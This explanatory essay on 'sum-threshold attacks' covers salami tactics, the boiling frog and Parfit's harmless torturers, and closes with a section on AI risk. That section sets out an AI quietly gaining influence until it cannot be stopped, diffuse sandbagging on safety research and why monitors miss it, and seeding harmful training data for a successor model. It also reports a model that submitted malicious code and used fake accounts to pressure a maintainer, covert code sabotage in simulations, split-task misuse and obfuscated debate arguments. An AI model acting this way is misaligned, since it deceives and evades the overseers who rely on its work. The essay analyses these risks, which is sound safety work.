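# Sum-threshold attacks: large harms made of parts too small to notice

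## What a sum-threshold attack is

A sum-threshold attack does a large harm through many acts, each too small to make anyone notice, object or step in. The harm grows with the total, but the people or systems that might stop it react to single acts. Examples include thousands of ordinary-looking requests that together knock a website offline, and months of small slights that leave someone afraid to speak freely.

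The name comes from the essay *Sum-threshold attacks* (TsviBT, 2023), posted on 8 September that year on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and artificial intelligence. TsviBT is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who formerly worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. LessWrong's moderators later curated the essay, selecting it for a wider readership. habryka, the moderator who announced the choice, had used the concept several times since reading the essay and thought it relevant to how AI would turn out. The connection to AI risk comes from readers, as the essay itself makes no argument about it.

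### The frog's lawsuit

TsviBT opens with a courtroom scene. A frog has lived for two years in a pan on a stove. It was healthy at first, but over six months something changed, and it ended up in hospital with third-degree burns. It blames its owner, Mr. Di'Alturner, who did something to the stove every day that he was home, after which the pan always seemed a bit hotter. (Whether real frogs sit still in slowly heating water is a separate question, and the story does not depend on the answer.)

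The owner's attorney challenges the individual turns of the dial rather than the burns, which the court has already seen in the exhibits. The local temperature can move by ten degrees in a day and the owner leaves his windows open, so the attorney asks how the frog can tell a turn of the dial from the weather. The frog cannot name one occasion on which, beyond a reasonable doubt, the owner caused the warming. The attorney adds that 30% of frogs in the state report slight, spontaneous warming at least once a month, and cuts the frog off when it tries to answer that its own warming came every day for weeks. Asked why it did not leave the pan, the frog says it did not notice each change at the time. The attorney concludes that grievous bodily harm requires intent, and that nobody could infer intent from a method the victim failed to notice. When the frog replies that it can now see a pattern,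 the attorney brings up the Salem witch trials.

The attorney can reasonably blame the weather for any one of the warmings, but weather is a much worse explanation for half a year of warmings that follow the dial and end in burns. Likewise, the figure about other frogs shows that a single warm day is unremarkable, but it has almost no bearing on a frog that grew warmer day after day.

### How the sum and the threshold come apart

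In TsviBT's general account, someone produces a large effect without drawing attention by spreading it over many channels. A channel is any separate route for part of the effect, such as an act, a person, an account or a day. For example, people normally open a door through one strong channel, a push of the hand. Someone could also open it by combining faint pushes from a hand and a foot, a breath, a weak motor in the hinge and a friend's tug at the doorknob with a magnet. An onlooker might not notice any one of these forces.

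The effect is the sum of all the parts, but the response depends on whether any one part crosses a threshold. TsviBT lists seven questions that can set the threshold: whether the act is legal, whether people notice it, whether they can describe it, whether it deserves a response, whether it matters enough to care about, whether it has only one possible reading, and whether it reveals intent. The same act can cross some of these thresholds and not others. An employee may notice every one of a boss's hints and still be unable to call any of them a breach of the rules. Someone else may describe a slight exactly and be told it is too trivial to pursue. The threshold is also not always the victim's. The frog missed the changes because each was too small to feel, and it then lost the argument in court because no single change proved intent.

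TsviBT also gives an arithmetic example. Alice sends Bob a list of 100 numbers through a go-between. Bob knows that she adds a little random noise to each number. The go-between wants the numbers that reach Bob to have a large total, without Bob suspecting anything.

The go-between could set the first number to 100 and leave the rest alone. That raises the total, but Bob will see at once that the first number does not fit the message. The go-between could instead add 1 to each of the 100 numbers. This raises the total by 100, and Bob can attribute each small shift to noise. It works only if Alice's noise is often about as large as 1. If the noise rarely went above 0.1, a shift of 1 would stand out in every position, and the go-between would need 1,000 numbers, each shifted by 0.1, to raise the total by 100.

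TsviBT calls this problem "norm mismatch". A norm is a rule for giving a single size to a whole list of numbers. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the entries. The ℓ∞ norm takes only the size of the largest entry. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If we treat the first method as adding 100 to one number, the three norms give these sizes for the two changes.

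| Change to the list | Sum (ℓ1) | Length (ℓ2) | Largest entry (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 to one number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add 1 to each of 100 numbers | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The go-between cares about the first column, and Bob looks at the last. The attacker and the observer measure size differently, and the attacker exploits the difference. Someone who asks "what is the worst thing that happened?" is using the ℓ∞ rule. An observer who used ordinary length would be harder to fool, but TsviBT points out that there would still be a mismatch. If the same 100 is spread over 10,000 numbers, the largest change falls to 0.01 and the length to 1, while the sum stays at 100.

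The example also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as one entry, which in practice is largely a matter of habit. TsviBT observes that we count "Alice picked up a cup" as a thing that happened, but not "Alice picked up her cup very slightly faster than usual every day ...", although the second may describe a larger change. An observer who recorded the whole month as one entry would see one large number instead of thirty negligible ones.

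### Why victims and onlookers struggle to prove it

In TsviBT's example, whenever Alice mentions plums, Bob looks slightly annoyed, turns away for a moment, or hardens his voice. Alice may never consciously notice, but she may still stop talking about plums, or more likely about food in general. Yelling at her would also have worked, but she would have known why she stopped.

If Alice does come to suspect something, she has to convince other people, and the usual way to show that someone did harm is to point to a harmful act. TsviBT imagines a listener who gives a victim of abuse two minutes to name the "top three examples" of the abuser's behaviour. An answer leaves out all but the three largest incidents, or 99% of them if there were 300, even though the request sounds fair. The three that remain are small and have innocent explanations, such as Bob being annoyed about something else that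 day.

A listener who hears out all 300 incidents may still reach the wrong answer by judging them one at a time. The listener weighs each incident alone against everything that favours the ordinary explanation, dismisses it, and turns to the next, without ever considering the incidents together. TsviBT compares this to an army that defeats its enemy's units separately.

A reader, quiet_NaN, pointed out that Bob could catch the go-between by adding up the deviations and checking whether the total was too large to be chance. TsviBT agreed but replied that the target often cannot run such a check, because it takes too much effort or the target does not know what to look for. Victims of verbal abuse face both problems, since pain and distraction make it hard to keep count and they often have no concept for what is going on. A judge who will hear only an itemised account then "imposes sum-sized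 costs on reporting a sum-sized attack".

An attacker can deliberately make small offences harder to punish. Duncan Sabien's *Thresholding* (2024) describes a closely related pattern in clubs and online communities, where one member commits a long series of minor offences. When someone finally objects to a clear but petty one, the offender fights the charge for weeks, uses every appeal and forces bystanders to take sides, so that nobody wants to enforce the rule again. Later the offender cites earlier acquittals as proof of persecution. The offender also picks different targets each time and leaves some people alone, so that members who compare notes find they have had very different experiences with the same person.

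The frog's attorney has a point, though, because people see patterns that are not there, and an accuser can invent one. A reader of Sabien's essay gave an example in which Alice bumps into Bob, who dislikes her. Bob recalls that she also bumped into him two months ago, and he tells the organiser of their meetup that she is carrying out a sum-threshold attack. The organiser, proud of having learned the concept, punishes her. Two accidental bumps do very little harm in total, and an accuser has to show that the total harm is large.

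### When everyone can see the total

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, an attacker overwhelms an online service with requests from many different users. The operator knows something is wrong because the service has stopped working, but TsviBT still counts this as a sum-threshold attack. Any one request could be legitimate, so the operator cannot prove that any one user is doing wrong, and blocking a single user achieves nothing.

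A reader called Dagon suspected that the examples were mostly theoretical or fictional. Dagon argued that there is always some visible effect that people notice and monitor, so even if a huge number of inputs makes the cause hard to find or stop, nobody is surprised that the thing is happening. TsviBT answered that verbal abuse of this kind does happen, and had happened to TsviBT. In a denial-of-service attack, TsviBT added, the threshold is whether a particular user is unambiguously part of the attack, so that it makes sense to ban or sue them. Dagon then withdrew the claim that the examples were not real, but argued that noticing a harm, fixing it and assigning blame for it are separate matters. In Dagon's view, people commonly notice most of these harms but don't understand them well enough to fix them. Dagon thought blame may play a part, but probably not the largest one.

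The revised objection improves the definition. TsviBT begins the essay by asking how to affect something a lot "without anyone noticing". This is too narrow even for the frog, whose burns are displayed in court. In every case, no single part sets off the response that would stop the attack. That response differs from case to case, and the difference matters. For example, if an operator can restore a service without working out who sent which request, an attacker gains little by keeping each user from looking suspicious.

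### Harm without an attacker

TsviBT also applies the idea to systemic oppression. A black customer who is refused service may not be able to tell whether the reason was racism or a misunderstanding. A woman who misses a promotion may not know whether it was because of her sex or her performance. There is an innocent explanation for each incident but not for a lifetime of them.

TsviBT illustrates this case with an image from the philosopher Marilyn Frye's *Oppression* (1983). Someone who looks closely at one wire of a birdcage cannot see why the bird does not fly around it, and inspecting every wire in turn, one a day, does not help. The reason becomes obvious when they step back and see the whole cage. Frye uses the image to explain why people who study the parts of an oppressive structure with care and good will can miss the structure. She then gives the example of men holding doors for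 women, which looks like courtesy. She argues that men do it whether or not it helps, even when they are infirm or loaded with packages and the woman is neither, and that the same men are seldom around when a woman could use help with the laundry or with typing a report at four in the morning.

Frye thinks no one has to intend the total harm. In her view, focusing on one man's conscious motives helps hide the pattern. To decide whether a barrier is part of oppression, she asks how it fits with other barriers and whom it benefits or harms. Malice alone doesn't make a harm oppressive either. A rich man who breaks a leg skiing because of someone's malicious negligence has been wronged, but he hasn't been oppressed.

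TsviBT's definition, by contrast, starts from an agent who spreads out an effect. In the exchange with Dagon, TsviBT raised the lack of an agent as a possible reason to leave oppression out, but did not settle the matter. Some cases fall between having one agent and having none. In one of the essay's examples, a person asks "where did you grow up?" because they want the listener out of the country. The question does little harm by itself, but other people with the same wish ask it too, and together they make the message clear without having met to plan it.

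It seems best to keep the word "attack" for cases in which someone intends the total harm, and to treat the others as harms with the same structure. TsviBT leaves room for this by suggesting "effect" as a substitute for "attack". The distinction matters in practice because an attacker can respond to a lower threshold for noticing by making each act smaller, whereas if nobody planned the harm, nobody will shrink the acts to keep them unnoticed.

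### Parts that work only in combination

The birdcage also fits the definition badly because confinement depends on how the wires are arranged, not only on how many there are. A hundred wires bundled in one corner would confine nothing, and Frye herself emphasizes how the barriers relate to one another.

Readers of the essay met the same difficulty with steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking material. Thane Ruthenis proposed it as an important example. In his scenario, a diner calls a meal "mind-blowing" instead of "amazing" to signal an accomplice to set off a bomb. Another reader, Dweomite, objected that by this logic every written text would qualify, since single letters are insignificant but together convey an idea. Letters do not add, though, because rearranging them destroys the idea, while a sum is the same in any order. TsviBT agreed, and gave this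 as the reason for leaving steganography out. The diner's remark is even less like a sum, since one word carries the whole signal.

Adversarial images are harder to place. These are pictures with slight changes to many pixels, which lead an AI image classifier to give the wrong answer although a person sees almost no difference. In one altered picture, of kit foxes, TsviBT could not see the distortion even with the pattern of changes alongside for comparison. The changes are tiny and the effect is large, but they might work like a sum or like a coded message. TsviBT proposes two tests and reports no results from either:

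- Multiply the changes by 1.1. If they work like a sum, the classifier should become more confident in its wrong answer.
- Set some of the changed pixels, chosen at random, back to neutral. If they work like a sum, much of the effect should remain.

The tests are useful beyond images. A flood of requests behaves like a sum, since 10% more requests add about 10% more load, and removing a random fifth of them leaves about four-fifths of the load. A birdcage fails both tests because thicker wires hold the bird no better, and removing a few at random may leave a gap it can fly through. An encrypted message can turn to nonsense if a few of its symbols change. Bob's treatment of Alice would probably pass. Slightly sharper looks would put her off plums sooner, and he could ignore every third mention without undoing the effect.

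## Salami tactics, the boiling frog and other older ideas

TsviBT ended the essay by asking whether the pattern already had a name. Dweomite, who also objected to counting steganography, began the top-rated comment with "I believe the preexisting name is 'salami slicing'".

TsviBT agreed that this was a close match but had two doubts. Slicing implies something to cut up, such as a sausage, a pile of money or a territory. Many of the standard examples also depend on someone getting used to a gradual advance, as when a child edges into the water or China builds up its presence in the South China Sea. A denial-of-service attack has neither. Peer pressure can also lack the gradual advance, if the person only has to decide yes or no. Dweomite replied that it is natural to see a distributed denial-of-service attack as an ordinary one cut into many pieces. A denial of service may be an abstraction,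 but so are money and alliances, the usual examples of things people slice.

Dweomite is right, at least about theft. A man who serviced fare boxes for the transit agency in Edmonton, Canada, used a magnet to lift out coins, taking 37 tonnes of them over 13 years, worth nearly CA$2.4 million. Another man opened 58,000 accounts with online brokers to collect the few cents that each broker deposits to verify a new customer. (The best-known case, a programmer who diverts rounded-off fractions of a cent from bank transactions, may be a legend.) These thefts don't depend on anyone getting used to them, and each coin adds the same amount to the total no matter when the thief takes it. TsviBT accepted one financial example without reservation, calling small errors in a company's accounts that add up to a serious one "centrally salami slicing". In politics, the term has a different history and a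 somewhat different meaning.

### How the Hungarian Communists sliced up a party

In November 1945 the centre-right Smallholders' Party won 57% of the vote in Hungary's general election, and the Communists won 17%. But Soviet troops occupied the country, and the Smallholders governed in a coalition with the Communists, who held the interior ministry and so controlled the police.

The Communists, led by Mátyás Rákosi, set out to remove the Smallholders gradually. They accused the party's right wing of being fascists or fascist sympathisers, and pressed the party to expel its own members. In March 1946 the party expelled 20 deputies. It had held 245 of the 409 seats in parliament, so it kept its majority, and its leaders could hope that the concession would satisfy the Communists.

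The centre of the party was forced out next. Around the start of 1947 the police said they had uncovered a conspiracy against the republic and implicated leading Smallholders. In February Soviet forces arrested Béla Kovács, the party's general secretary. At the end of May the prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, resigned under threat while in Switzerland. Then the left wing lost its more independent members, which left the party mainly with people willing to work with the Communists. In the election that August the Smallholders' share of the vote fell to about 15%, and by 1949 voters had only a single list of candidates.

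Everyone noticed all of this. The threshold was the point at which one more loss would be worth a break with the Communists and the army behind them. The slices also did more than add up, because each expulsion left fewer people to resist the next one. The Communists would have found it much harder to start with the prime minister. The later slices were not small, and force seems to explain them better than stealth does.

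The origin of the phrase is less certain than most accounts suggest. Richard Maass, in *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without provoking a major war, dates it to the late 1940s at the latest, when Rákosi boasted of "cutting them off like slices of salami". But the usually quoted speech dates from 1952, and in one translation Rákosi refers to an approach already "known as" the salami tactic. The historian Norman Stone suggests that Zoltán Pfeiffer, the fiercely anti-communist leader of the Hungarian Independence Party, may have coined the phrase. If so, Rákosi's boast reused an opponent's accusation.

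### Why no single slice is worth a fight

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a promise to resist can fail against small steps. His example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his bare feet submerged, so he is not yet "in" the water. He stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He starts to wade without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he keeps going back and forth. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

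The child succeeds because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. Schelling points out that a government sworn to defend its border is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across. The commitment does not operate below some threshold, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies. A rival can find out by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. It can call the incident an accident if the other side objects, or treat it as a precedent and go a little further next time if nobody does.

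In Maass's model, one state changes the situation without asking, for example by occupying a strip of land, and its rival must accept the change or retaliate. The rival should accept if it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it could expect to save. Suppose each slice is worth 1 to the defender, the defender's losses from a fight would be 20, and the attacker intends to take 30 slices. A defender who considers only the current slice will give way every time and lose 30, while one who foresaw the whole plan would fight over the first slice. But if fighting cannot recover what is already lost, then after ten slices only 20 remain to be saved, and even a defender who now understands the plan gains nothing by fighting.

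The attacker therefore needs each slice to look as if it will be the last. Maass cites Hitler, who justified the annexation of Austria by appealing to national self-determination, a principle many people accepted. States can also blame a local commander or private citizens. The attacker prefers changes that are hard to undo, because then the defender has to start the fight. Maass reports a finding by Dan Altman that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by simply taking it than by threatening to. The figure includes both one-off and repeated seizures.

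Salami tactics can fail when the state using them misjudges how much its rival will tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviet Union made this mistake with the United States over Cuba before the missile crisis of 1962. He also suggested that a state that sometimes reacts when it does not need to will tempt fewer rivals to probe it.

TsviBT's definition allows for all this, since one of its thresholds is whether an act is worth addressing. Maass's definition is narrower in that it requires a lasting rivalry. It is also wider, because he treats salami tactics as a policy rather than a result. A first slice therefore counts even if the rival takes it back, whereas a sum-threshold attack needs many parts.

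Schelling also discusses a landlord who wants a tenant out and turns off the water and electricity instead of using force. One evening without them is a nuisance, but after enough such evenings the tenant leaves. Neither of TsviBT's doubts about the older name applies here, because the landlord doesn't cut anything up and each day is no worse than the one before.

### When the baseline moves

TsviBT considered "frogboiling" as a name and found it too specific, because the boiling frog is also about getting used to a new normal. Creeping normality is the general term for this: people accept a large change because it comes gradually and they compare each stage with the one just before. Jared Diamond used the idea to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last trees. The forest disappeared over decades, so no single year looked very different from the previous one.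 (Other researchers dispute this history of the island.)

In a sum-threshold attack, the baseline does not have to move. Suppose a frog's pan warms by 0.1 °C a day. After 180 days, a frog that compares today with yesterday finds a difference of 0.1 °C, while one that recorded the first day's temperature finds a difference of 18 °C. A record of the starting point is enough to expose the change. A similar record would not help Alice, whose friend Bob looks annoyed whenever she mentions plums. His hundredth look is no sharper than his first, so she would have to count the looks. The frog story that opens TsviBT's essay is therefore a slightly misleading introduction to the general idea.

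The evidence about real frogs is mixed. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated water by about 3.8 °C a minute, and an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C. Three years later Heinzmann heated water from 21 °C to 37.5 °C over some 90 minutes, or less than 0.2 °C a minute, and reported that frogs stayed where they were. In 1875 Carl Fratscher heated two frogs at about 0.13 °C a minute, and both stayed in the water until they stopped breathing. Another frog tried to get out when he raised the rate to 0.6 °C a minute. A reader of TsviBT's essay asked German speakers to check Heinzmann's paper. They found that his experiments failed whenever he heated the water faster than 0.3 °C a minute, and one of the German speakers was not sure that the frogs, which had gone rigid, were dead.

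Biologists who reject the story often rely on tests at about 1 °C a minute, in which frogs do jump out. These tests do not contradict the older results, since Heinzmann's frogs also moved when heated much more slowly than that. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) came closer to a real test in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*. They heated bullfrogs in a dry metal container at 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate made no clear difference. This counts against the story because their slowest rates were about the same as Heinzmann's, but they heated the frogs faster than Fratscher did and did not use water.

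### Offenders who wear down the rules

The persistent offender in Sabien's essay also keeps most acts just below the level at which a club would respond. One reviewer, who manages communities, called this the most useful new idea of the past three years. The reviewer's shorthand for it was "2.9ing", from an imagined scale on which the rules take effect at 3 and the offender stops at 2.9.

Sabien's offender also tries to change what people will tolerate. The drawn-out fights wear people down, so that by June they say nothing about an act they would have challenged in January. Schelling saw states do the same when they turned an unchallenged trespass into a precedent. The go-between who adds 1 to each of Alice's numbers has no such effect on Bob, who would find the last number as suspicious as the first. The order of the acts also matters more in Sabien's case, because a long fight over a small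 charge protects the offender only if further offences follow it.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks whether an act can be wrong if its effect is too small to notice. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom has one victim and turns the switch on a machine a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain perceptibly worse, but after a thousand turns the victim is in agony, much as the frog is boiled by small increases in heat.

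Parfit then changes the arrangement so that each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still suffers a thousand turns, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

Parfit thinks the torturers plainly act wrongly, and he offers two explanations. The first is that pain can become worse without the sufferer noticing, so each torturer does a very small harm to a thousand people. The second is that even if an act harms no one, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Each torturer knows that the others are pressing their buttons and what the result will be, so he can't excuse himself by pointing to his own press alone. On this view, people can share in a wrong without planning it together, provided they know enough about what the others are doing.

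Shelly Kagan challenged the need for this second explanation in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose we ask a victim after every turn how much it hurts. The answer is "not at all" at the start and "terribly" at the end, so it must change at some turn. Kagan concludes that some turns do make a perceptible difference. A torturer doesn't know whether his will be one of them, but he knows it might be, and even a small chance of causing a noticeable jump in pain is enough to make the act wrong, so we don't need to appeal to what the group does.

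Julia Nefsky replied the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* that a change in the answer does not prove a change in the feeling. "Terribly" has no sharp boundary, so a victim in a borderline case may give different answers about pain that feels the same. This seems a good reply to Kagan's claim that there must be a noticeable jump. It leaves open Parfit's first explanation, that pain can get worse without the victim noticing.

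### How the ideas compare

"Salami slicing" already described the stolen coins well, so the name "sum-threshold attack" was not needed there. It is more useful for floods of requests and for Bob's looks, where "salami tactics" would wrongly suggest a series of retreats and "boiling frog" a victim who had got used to something. Another reader, Mir, argued that a good name should come to mind when someone is in the situation it describes, and "sum-threshold" probably doesn't. TsviBT preferred a name that describes the structure, which at least makes it easier to see where the older ideas differ.

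| Idea | Is there an attacker? | Are the parts simultaneous or successive? | Does the baseline shift? | Do the effects add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-threshold attack | Yes | Either | Not necessarily | Yes, at least roughly |
| Salami slicing of money | Yes | Usually successive | No | Yes |
| Salami tactics in politics | Yes | Successive | Often | Partly, as early gains make later ones easier |
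| Boiling frog, creeping normality | Not necessarily | Successive | Yes | Usually |
| Sabien's thresholding | Yes | Successive | Often, as enforcement weakens | Partly, as the order matters |
| Parfit's harmless torturers | Yes, a thousand | Simultaneous | No | The turns do, but philosophers dispute whether each one does harm |

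## Where the pattern appears in AI risk

habryka, the moderator who curated TsviBT's essay, thought the concept relevant to how AI would turn out but gave no example. A reader called Dalmert gave one. If AI systems improve too slowly for one of them to seize power at once, Dalmert suggested, a superhuman system could gain influence in steps that nobody notices, and stay hidden until it was reasonably sure that nobody could stop it.

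Dalmert offered this as a possibility, not an observation. Another reader, Viliam, imagined a smaller version as a science-fiction plot, in which an AI steers people by choosing between synonyms for each word they read. Viliam did not expect this to work, since the world is too noisy to predict such tiny influences, and the effect of a text is probably not the sum of the effects of its words. The second problem also arises when people misuse AI, because the combined effect of harmless-looking requests can be nothing like the sum of their separate effects.

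### People who spread misuse over many requests

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and gave them to Claude without the full context.

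This is a split task, meaning a harmful task divided into requests to an AI system that each look harmless. It meets half of TsviBT's definition, since the attackers wanted each request to stay below the level at which Claude would refuse. But Claude surveyed a network, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and then extracted data, and each stage depended on the one before. The harm therefore didn't grow steadily with each request, and a spy who never got the passwords might end up with nothing. The effects add up only across targets, because thirty attempts produce more break-ins than one.

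The campaign also became conspicuous. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The evidence that the campaign happened is good, but it comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company could see only what the attackers did with Claude.

Copying Claude's abilities fits the definition better. In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is normal, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes seven Chinese AI developers using it on Claude covertly and without permission. Anthropic attributed the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly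 3 million exchanges a day. One of the operators' two main pools of accounts held nearly 5,000.

A model learns almost nothing from a single exchange, and a request for help with software looks like what paying customers send all day. The value comes from having many exchanges, so a copier who lost a random fifth of them would still have most of it. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second and continued copying.

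The campaigns differed in how thinly they spread their requests. Dividing Anthropic's figures gives a rough average for three of them.

| Developer | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million in a day | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in 10 days | about 6 |

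Moonshot's figure covers questions from its own customers. Moonshot secretly passed these to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. Six requests a day is unremarkable for one account. A person could hardly type 860 a day, though a company running automated software might send that many. Alibaba seems to have relied less on keeping each account's activity inconspicuous than on having plenty of spare accounts.

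Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was the target and competes with the companies it accuses. However, OpenAI and Google have also reported covert distillation of their models. The size of the harm is less clear. Anthropic has an obvious commercial loss, but it also argues that the public is at risk, because a copied model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. In its own experiments, copying helped a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. These experiments show what a copied model could do, but they do not show that one has caused harm.

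### AI systems that do slightly worse work

An AI system could also be the attacker. In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) examined nine ways its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a later catastrophe. One was "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, where sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic's researchers use Claude in their work, so a model working against safety research could write slightly buggy code, pursue unpromising ideas, or give the wrong answer when asked what is causing a bug. Each act would be easy and look like an ordinary mistake. To do serious damage, the model would have to act this way very often without doing dramatically worse on safety research than people would expect from its other work.

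A model that deliberately does slightly worse on safety tasks is carrying out something close to a pure sum-threshold attack, with its ordinary errors hiding the deliberate ones. Suppose it completes 80% of its other tasks but only 76% of its safety tasks. Over 100 safety tasks, chance alone commonly moves the success rate by about 4 percentage points, so nobody could tell that the gap was real. Over 10,000 tasks, chance moves it by only about 0.4 points, and the gap is obvious. Its cause would still be unclear, because safety tasks may simply be harder and there is no record of how well the model would have done if it had tried.

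Anthropic thought Opus 4 was unlikely to do this, mainly because it had found no sign that the model had stable, dangerous goals. It also noted that people took part in every critical stage of the research, so selective sandbagging would probably not make any one experiment or safeguard take more than three times as long. It rated monitoring as only a weak protection. A complicated plot would probably leave traces in the reasoning the model writes before it acts, but a model can do a poor job without a plan when the opportunity is obvious, and it might then write nothing suspicious. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

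Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 could do deliberately poor machine-learning research without a weaker AI monitor catching it. The model generally either sabotaged the work obviously enough to be caught or did adequate work. A sum-threshold attack requires sabotage that does harm without being noticed, which Opus 4 mostly failed to produce. Anthropic gave the result little weight because researchers find it hard to draw out a model's full ability to sandbag.

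In another pathway in the report with a similar structure, a model that writes training data for its successor could slip in examples that give the successor harmful goals. It would have to include enough of them to have an effect, make each one subtle enough to leave no proof, and keep the number of suspicious examples too low to prompt an investigation. Anthropic doubted that very subtle examples could do acute harm even in large numbers, because ordinary training on clean data would tend to outweigh them.

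Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered two stronger models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called "Model 2". The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. In a later document about its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company had not caught a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, across many tasks.

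One of the main arguments in the August report is that a misaligned model would have to try many times to do serious harm. Many of those attempts would take place where Anthropic was monitoring, and detecting one would probably be enough to prompt a response. Anthropic was right to leave diffuse sandbagging out of this argument, because more attempts help a monitor only if it can recognise at least one of them. The company argued instead that sandbagging was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and might still be caught.

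In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agreed that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time. He was less confident that they would catch a model that underperforms because it lacks motivation, which he thought already happens to some extent, though not enough to be a serious problem yet. Such a model may have no goal in doing poor work, in which case the harm would have no attacker. Mowshowitz also questioned whether Anthropic would notice much larger problems. In one evaluation, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of past tests.

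There is some evidence that models will sabotage work in individual cases. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which leading models covertly changed code or mislabelled material. These separate acts in staged settings make deliberate underperformance more believable, but they don't show that a model would coordinate small failures over thousands of tasks.

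### An AI model that used fake accounts

Researchers have observed an AI system using several false identities to pressure someone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it. The institute described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said that no harm resulted.

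The fake accounts resemble a sum-threshold attack. A maintainer can easily ignore one impatient message, but several from apparently unconnected people look like real demand, and no single message proves a plot. Human attackers seem to have used this method on XZ Utils, a widely used set of file-compression tools. In 2022 several accounts complained about slow progress and urged its overstretched maintainer to share control. The maintainer shared it with a contributor known as Jia Tan, who had been sending in useful work and who hid a backdoor in a release in early 2024.

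The malicious code was a single harmful act, so it does not fit the pattern. A maintainer who recognised it would have needed no other evidence. The accounts were a way to get the code accepted. They also depended on the maintainer believing that they belonged to different people, whereas a request in a denial-of-service attack uses the same capacity whoever sends it. It seems best to describe the incident as an ordinary attack that used a small sum-threshold attack as one of its tools.

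When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they thought the situation was real. The incident is good evidence that a model can invent several people and use them together. Dalmert's scenario requires much more, including a long-term aim and consistently small steps towards it.

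### Arguments with a thousand nearly certain steps

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone judges between them. A false argument must contain a flaw, and the opposing system should be able to point it out.

Beth Barnes described a way debate can fail, the obfuscated arguments problem, in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't name a false step, so the judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted.

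Nisan, a reader of TsviBT's essay, proposed it as an example of a sum-threshold attack and gave a toy version: for every cubic centimetre in Texas, your missing earring is not there, so it is not in Texas. Even a layer one centimetre deep across the state would require about 7 quadrillion of these claims. If the earring is in that layer, only one claim is false, and a judge who checks a million at random will almost certainly miss it.

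Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Any step the judge picks looks nearly certain, but the argument as a whole probably contains a mistake. Each step adds 0.001 expected errors, so the whole argument contains one error on average.

A judge who knew that each step was 99.9% likely to be right could do this calculation, but judges usually don't know this. If each step were 99.9999% likely to be right, the whole argument would be 99.9% reliable. A judge who checked 50 steps of that argument would almost certainly find no mistake, but would also find none about 95% of the time in the argument with 99.9% reliable steps. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, since many true conclusions need them.

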